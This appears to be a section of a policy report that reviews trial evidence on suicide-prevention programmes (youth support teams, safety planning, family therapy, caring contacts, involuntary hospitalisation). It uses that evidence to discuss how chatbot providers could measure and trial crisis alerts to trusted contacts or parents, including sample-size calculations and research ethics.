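The Youth-Nominated Support Team is more like Trusted Contact than any other programme tested in trials. Cheryl King, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues asked teenagers in psychiatric hospitals to name people who could support them once they went home.

*Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* (King, Kramer and colleagues, 2006) reports the first trial, which included 289 suicidal teenagers. Half received usual treatment, and the rest also had a support team for six months. The team could include one friend their own age. The programme had no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts. Girls with a support team reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but only in an analysis limited to those who had taken part. Girls who take part may differ from those who don't, so this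 is weak evidence of a benefit.

*Youth-Nominated Support Team–Version II for Suicidal Adolescents* (King, Klaus and colleagues, 2009) tested a shorter version that allowed only adults as supporters. The trial randomly assigned 223 teenagers to a support team and 225 to usual treatment alone. Those with a team named an average of 3.4 adults from their family, school or community.

The adults had much more help than a trusted contact gets. According to CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, a mental health professional met with them for about an hour to explain the teenager's problems and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, available emergency services and how to talk to the teenager. The professional then phoned each adult weekly for three months and encouraged them to contact the teenager every week. That is about 40 calls per teenager if every call took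 place. OpenAI sends a trusted contact one limited message with a link to guidance.

Even with this support, the programme had no effect on suicide attempts. Among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once, suicidal thoughts fell faster in the first six weeks, but the difference did not last. A year later, the two groups had similar levels of suicidal thoughts, depression and hopelessness. In 2014, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, rated the programme "No Effects".

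King, Arango and colleagues later checked national death records for the same 448 people, 11 to 14 years after they entered hospital (*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, 2019).

| Cause of death | Usual treatment | With a support team |
|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 8 | 0 |
| Suicide | 3 | 1 |
| Other causes | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 2 |

The death rate in the usual-treatment group was 6.6 times as high as in the support group (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 29.4). The gap is too large to dismiss easily, and the random assignment and official records make it more credible. The support group also reported more alcohol and drug use at the start, which would normally put it at higher risk of overdose.

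But there were only 15 deaths, and three more in the support group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Suicide deaths alone did not differ significantly between the groups. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) warned that the result could be a false positive, because the researchers had measured many outcomes and had not chosen death as a main one in advance. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* also cautioned against drawing conclusions from so few deaths. CrimeSolutions raised its rating of the program to "Promising" in 2020.

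It is also unclear how three months of support could prevent overdoses a decade later. The adults may have encouraged teenagers to stay in treatment. In the first year, the support group attended an average of 26.2 outpatient therapy sessions, compared with 22.5 in the other group. In the support group, 12.1% received outpatient drug or alcohol treatment, compared with 6.0% in the other group, a difference of about 14 people at most. That could explain part of the difference in deaths, but probably not all of it.

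These trials give little reason to expect that one message to an untrained friend will prevent suicide attempts over the following year. However, the nominated adults offered general support, and no system alerted them on the night a teenager was in crisis, so the trials didn't test whether such an alert helps.

### Safety planning with follow-up calls

Safety planning has had better results, at least when staff follow up with the patient. In 2018, Barbara Stanley and colleagues published a study of 1,640 patients who had gone to American veterans' emergency departments in a suicidal crisis but did not need admission. Staff at five departments wrote a safety plan with each patient and phoned them afterwards, while four other departments gave their usual care, Psychiatric News (2018) reported. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the patients with plans attempted suicide or showed other suicidal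 behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those given usual care.

The patients with plans received an average of 3.7 calls, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which also noted that the researchers chose the comparison departments retrospectively. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the departments may have differed in other ways. The review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* wrongly calls the study a randomised trial. It also cites pooled adult studies in which safety planning lowered the risk of suicidal behaviour by 43%. It found less evidence for teenagers, though in one trial a family-based session in the emergency department raised the share who received follow-up care from 76% to 92%.

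An earlier study came closer to testing an alert because staff also phoned a friend or relative of some patients. Ivan Miller and colleagues followed nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals. Brown University (2017) reported that those who received screening, a safety plan and follow-up calls had a 20% lower relative risk of attempting suicide than those who received usual care, and made 30% fewer attempts in total. The hospitals introduced the programme in stages, so the researchers compared patients from different periods. In the middle stage, staff screened more patients but didn't provide the follow-up programme, and the share who attempted suicide hardly fell, which suggests that detecting the danger helped little without follow-up.

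The best recent test is a randomized trial, *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intention of acting on them. A clinician made a safety plan with half of them and phoned them after their release. Among the 655 people who returned to the community, the planning group had 42% fewer suicide events over a year than the group given standard care. These events included attempts, preparations for an attempt, related hospital stays and suicide deaths.

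About the same share of each group had at least one event, 55% with a plan and 53% without. The groups differed most in how many people had repeated crises, with 3.5% of the planning group and 8.6% of the others having ten or more events. The plan and calls therefore seem to have made crises less frequent for people who had many, but not to have prevented the first one after release. A provider that looks only at each user's first crisis after an alert could miss this kind of benefit.

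Few calls were needed. Weinstock and colleagues aimed for at least four per person, but participants completed an average of 2.4, and only 27% completed four or more. A chatbot provider could plausibly arrange that much follow-up. But in the study, the clinician who made the plan also made the calls, and participants knew who was phoning and why.

### Family-based treatment

Companies that alert parents assume that parents will help. The largest trial of family therapy for self-harm shows that getting parents to help effectively is hard even with a professional present. Cottrell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of systemic family therapy versus treatment as usual for young people*, randomly assigned 832 British 11- to 17-year-olds who had self-harmed at least twice to family therapy or usual treatment. Over the next 18 months, 28% of the family therapy group and 25% of the usual-treatment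 group went to hospital after harming themselves again, a difference that chance could explain.

The comparison group also received care from mental health services, so the trial doesn't show that parents make no difference. The trial also shows how much work may go into improving their response. According to *Trajectories of parent criticism across treatment for youth self‐harm*, families had about eight 75-minute sessions over six months, and therapists prioritized critical, hostile or dismissive remarks. A parent who receives an alert at midnight has no therapist there to help them hold back such remarks.

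Smaller trials have had more encouraging results. In a 2017 trial of 42 adolescents by Joan Asarnow and colleagues, none of those who received a family-centred therapy attempted suicide within three months, while several in the comparison group did. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* includes another family-based programme, which improved family functioning but had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. A parental alert could similarly improve relations at home without reducing the danger, so surveying parents about their satisfaction would not show whether it made their children safer.

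### Caring contacts

Caring contacts are short messages that express concern and ask for nothing. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published the first trial in 2001. They studied 843 people who had left psychiatric hospital and then refused or dropped out of treatment. They sent letters to 389 people at least four times a year for five years and sent none to the other 454. In the first two years, 7 people in the letter group and 16 in the no-letter group died by suicide. After five years the totals were 15 and 21, and the difference was no longer clear.

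Later research supports a modest benefit at most. In 2015, Allison Milner and colleagues pooled trials of letters, calls and similar brief contacts. They found about a third fewer episodes of self-harm per person, but no clear fall in the share of people who harmed themselves again or died by suicide. The jail trial had a similar result. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* (2026) summarised evidence that caring contacts may reduce self-reported suicide attempts over a year, with mixed results for suicide deaths and hospital visits.

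A chatbot provider might want to automate caring contacts because they are brief and cheap and can be sent by text, but a single message from software is unlikely to have the same effect as Motto and Bostrom's letters. Those letters came from a staff member who had met the patient, and repeated letters showed the patient that the sender hadn't forgotten them. Current programmes usually send messages for one to two years, according to *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*.

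### One alert or continuing contact

The more successful programmes all involve repeated contact with a clinician, a therapist or a letter writer. OpenAI and Meta send an alert and leave the rest to the recipient. Some friends will keep calling for months, and the alert may then lead to similar support. Others will call once, be told that everything is fine and not know what to do next.

There is still a good case for a single alert. Suicidal crises often pass within hours or days, and restricting access to dangerous means has reduced suicide rates in several countries. A friend who arrives in time, stays the night and moves dangerous items out of reach might save a life even if they did nothing else. None of the trials above measured that benefit, because staff started the support after a crisis rather than during one. The benefit depends on speed, so an alert that arrives the next morning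 would help mostly by leading to the kind of continuing support that the trials tested.

Providers could combine the two. After an alert, staff could call the recipient within a day and again over the next few weeks, as King's team did with the nominated adults. In the earlier worked example, about 1,330 alerts went out each week for a million enrolled users. Three ten-minute calls per alert would take 665 hours a week, or about 17 full-time staff in addition to the 26 reviewers. This would be expensive, but it would make the service more like the programmes supported by evidence. Staff could also call the user, if the user agreed.

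### Police visits and involuntary hospital care

An alert can also lead to force if the recipient calls the police or asks a hospital to detain the user. The best evidence on what happens next is worrying. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel et al., 2025) studied people whom doctors evaluated for involuntary hospital care in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where both relatives and police can request an evaluation.

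Some doctors hospitalise people more readily than others, and chance largely decided which doctor each person saw. The study used this to estimate the effect of hospitalisation in cases where one doctor would have hospitalised the person and another would not. In these cases, hospitalisation more than doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months, and nearly doubled the risk of being charged with a violent crime. The study also found signs that hospitalisation disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may partly explain the harm.

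The finding covers one county and doesn't apply to people whom almost any doctor would admit. Someone who has just attempted suicide may well need hospital care, with or without their consent. But a chatbot alert often concerns someone whose level of risk is unclear, and if the recipient panics, the user could become one of the borderline cases that the finding does cover. In a 2020 study, Joshua Jordan and Dale McNiel found that psychiatric patients who felt more coerced at admission were more likely to attempt suicide after they left. This is only a correlation, though it held after they adjusted for other risk factors.

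These results are another reason to start with the least forceful help. They also mean that a provider can't treat a hospital admission as proof that an alert worked. If a company reported that 500 alerts had led to hospital care, outsiders would need to know how many patients went willingly and how they were doing three months later to judge whether the alerts helped.

### Measuring a deployed system

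A provider can check whether its system works as intended without waiting for a trial. The table lists seven measures, each alongside a figure that is easier to obtain but could mislead.

| Measure | What to count | A misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Share of all eligible users with an active contact or linked parent | Share of invitations that people accept |
| Sensitivity | Share of seeded crises that lead to an alert | Share in which the chatbot gives a hotline number |
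| Precision | Share of alerts that concern a real crisis, checked with the people involved | Share of flags that reviewers approve |
| Delay | Time from the first crisis message until the recipient opens the alert | Average time for human review |
| Recipient response | Share of recipients who reach the user, and how soon | Share of messages delivered |
| User harm | Violence, forced hospital stays, unwanted police visits and exposed secrets | Complaints to customer support |
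| Later use | Whether users return and still confide | Fall in the number of crisis conversations |

A seeded crisis is a test conversation written to represent a known level of danger. Providers can use seeded crises to measure sensitivity without searching ordinary conversations for crises their software missed. If 0.15% of conversations involve a crisis, staff would have to read about 40,000 random conversations to find 60 crises. Seeded tests need far less reading and don't intrude on anyone's privacy, but they are useful only if they resemble real users' conversations.

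Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* set a 95% pass mark for ChatGPT's handling of five severe harms, though not for parental alerts. To show with 95% confidence that its alert system catches at least 95% of crises, OpenAI would need the system to catch 59 seeded crises in a row. Each test should use a separate account, and reviewers should not know which conversations are tests. Outsiders should run some of the tests and disclose their own interests. Common Sense Media, for example, says its institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, but keeps control over what it publishes.

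A median can hide long delays. If nine alerts each take half an hour and a tenth takes three days, the median delay is half an hour, even though one parent found out far too late. A provider should publish the median delay, the delay for the slowest tenth of alerts, and the share of alerts that nobody opened. In August, before their colleagues had tested the system, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI for the delay and the number of missed alerts.

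To measure precision and harm, the provider has to ask people what happened. It could ask users whether they were glad of the alert, whether it was right, and whether anyone came. Recipients should get a separate survey, because a recipient who is a controlling partner may report that everything went well. Those who suffered most may be least likely to reply, so staff should also phone a random sample of non-respondents. If the user might be living with an abuser, the follow-up needs to be as discreet as the alert.

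Later use is the hardest measure to interpret. A user who stops talking about suicide may have recovered, found a therapist, moved to another chatbot or decided to keep quiet. The studies of teenagers and doctors suggest that some will keep quiet. A provider could compare users after an alert with similar users whose conversations reviewers read but did not escalate. It could also survey former users to find any who left ChatGPT to spend time with a friend instead, a good outcome that usage data alone would not show.

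### How many people a trial would need

These measures can show whether alerts arrive and what people think of them. To find out whether alerts prevent suicide attempts or deaths, researchers have to compare people who get the safeguard with similar people who don't. Attempts are uncommon and deaths are rare, so the comparison has to include a lot of people.

Suppose a share *p*₁ of the comparison group and a smaller share *p*₂ of the group with alerts attempt suicide during the trial. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

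*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a trial of useless alerts would produce a false positive 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

If alerts reduced the share of people attempting suicide from 2% to 1.5%, a difference of 0.005, the formula gives a sample size of about 10,800 people in each group. The table applies the same formula to other outcomes. The figures entered into the formula are assumptions.

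| Outcome | Comparison group | Group with the safeguard | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient replies within an hour | 50% | 60% | 385 |
| Attempt, among users at very high risk | 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |
| Attempt, among users at raised risk | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Same, if only 10% accept an offer to enrol | 2% | 1.95% | 1.2 million |
| Suicide death | 20 per 100,000 | 16 per 100,000 | 1.8 million |

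Low enrolment increases the number of participants needed the most. If researchers offer a trusted contact to everyone in one group but only a tenth accept, the other nine-tenths get no benefit. The difference between the groups then shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, and the trial needs more than 100 times as many people. Comparing only those who accepted with everyone else would avoid this but would be misleading, because people who accept may have closer friends or want help more.

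Suicide deaths are too rare for most studies to show whether an intervention prevents them. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* (2025) combined 24 trials with 3,470 adolescents and found 6 deaths among those who received therapy and 15 among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weinstock's trial recorded only three confirmed suicides in a group at extremely high risk. A chatbot provider could recruit many more people than either study, but a trial with suicide attempts as its main outcome would produce an answer much sooner than one that measured deaths.

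### Trials that providers could run

The simplest trial would randomise who is invited to enrol. At sign-up, or after an update, half of adult users would see a question about naming a trusted contact. The other half would still find the feature in the settings, as they do now. Researchers would compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they enrolled. Nobody would lose existing protection, and the trial would also show how many people enrol when ChatGPT asks them directly.

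About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a year. If 10% of the people invited to this trial enrolled and the alerts cut their risk by a quarter, the trial would need about 4.1 million people in each group. That is still less than 1% of the more than one billion weekly users OpenAI claims.

The larger obstacle is that OpenAI usually doesn't know who has attempted suicide. It could survey users after a year, but the survey would miss those who had died and the many who didn't answer. With users' permission, an independent research centre could match their identities to hospital and death records and give OpenAI only the totals. This would require millions of people to share their identities, so a trial limited to consenting users at raised risk would be more realistic.

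Another option is a staggered rollout, in which a provider launches the feature country by country in random order and compares places that have it with those still waiting. Eight emergency departments tested screening and safety planning in a similar way, starting at different times, and recorded 43% fewer suicides and suicide-related visits. But their staff reached a large share of patients. A region might have 10 million adult users, 2,000 of whom die by suicide in a year. If only 1% enrol and alerts reduce deaths among them by a fifth, about four fewer people would die. The yearly total could easily rise or fall by 45 through chance alone, so regional statistics would not show the effect.

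Providers could also copy the method of Emanuel and colleagues. Some reviewers presumably approve alerts more readily than others, and if the system assigns conversations to whoever is free, chance partly decides whether a borderline case leads to an alert. Researchers could then compare what happens to users whose cases go to strict and lenient reviewers. The comparison would show whether alerts help users in borderline cases, which is the most important question for setting the threshold. Providers wouldn't have to withhold any alerts for research, but they would need reliable information about what happened to users afterwards.

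The most practical first trial would send every alert recipient the current message and randomly assign half of them to also get a follow-up call from trained staff. With 385 recipients in each group, researchers could detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who reply or confirm that they have reached the user. They could then follow the users for a year to see whether continuing support reduces repeated crises. A provider with a million enrolled users and the alert rate in the worked example could recruit enough recipients within weeks, even if many declined.

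### The ethics of an experiment

It would be wrong to promise alerts to users enrolled in Trusted Contact and secretly withhold them from half. Someone in the comparison group might rely on a friend being told and die because no alert was sent. But not every trial would be unethical, because nobody knows whether the alerts help on balance. Offering them to hundreds of millions of people without a trial is also an experiment on users, and it lacks the comparison group that would help show whether the alerts work.

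Technology companies have a poor record of explaining such research to their users. In 2014, Facebook researchers reported that they had changed the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds to see whether it affected what those people wrote. The users had agreed to the site's general terms but not to this study, and many were angry when they found out. A suicide prevention trial needs separate, plain consent, particularly if researchers will look at medical records. For a trial that only changes when a sign-up question appears, an ethics board might reasonably accept a public notice and a way to opt out.

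People at risk may be willing to take part in a trial. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 66% of participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year said safety was a very or extremely important goal for a chatbot. Trial participants would still need protection. Weinstock's team monitored both groups for a year and referred people to emergency care when necessary, and a chatbot provider should do at least as much. An independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial if either group is doing clearly worse.

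People who receive alerts are also participants in a trial, since it may ask them to report on a frightening night and keep supporting someone for months. Research with teenagers is harder still, because it normally requires a parent's permission as well as the teenager's agreement. That rule protects most teenagers but could exclude those with violent parents, whom an alert is most likely to harm. An ethics board could let an independent adult give permission instead, as some boards already do when asking a parent would put a young person at risk.
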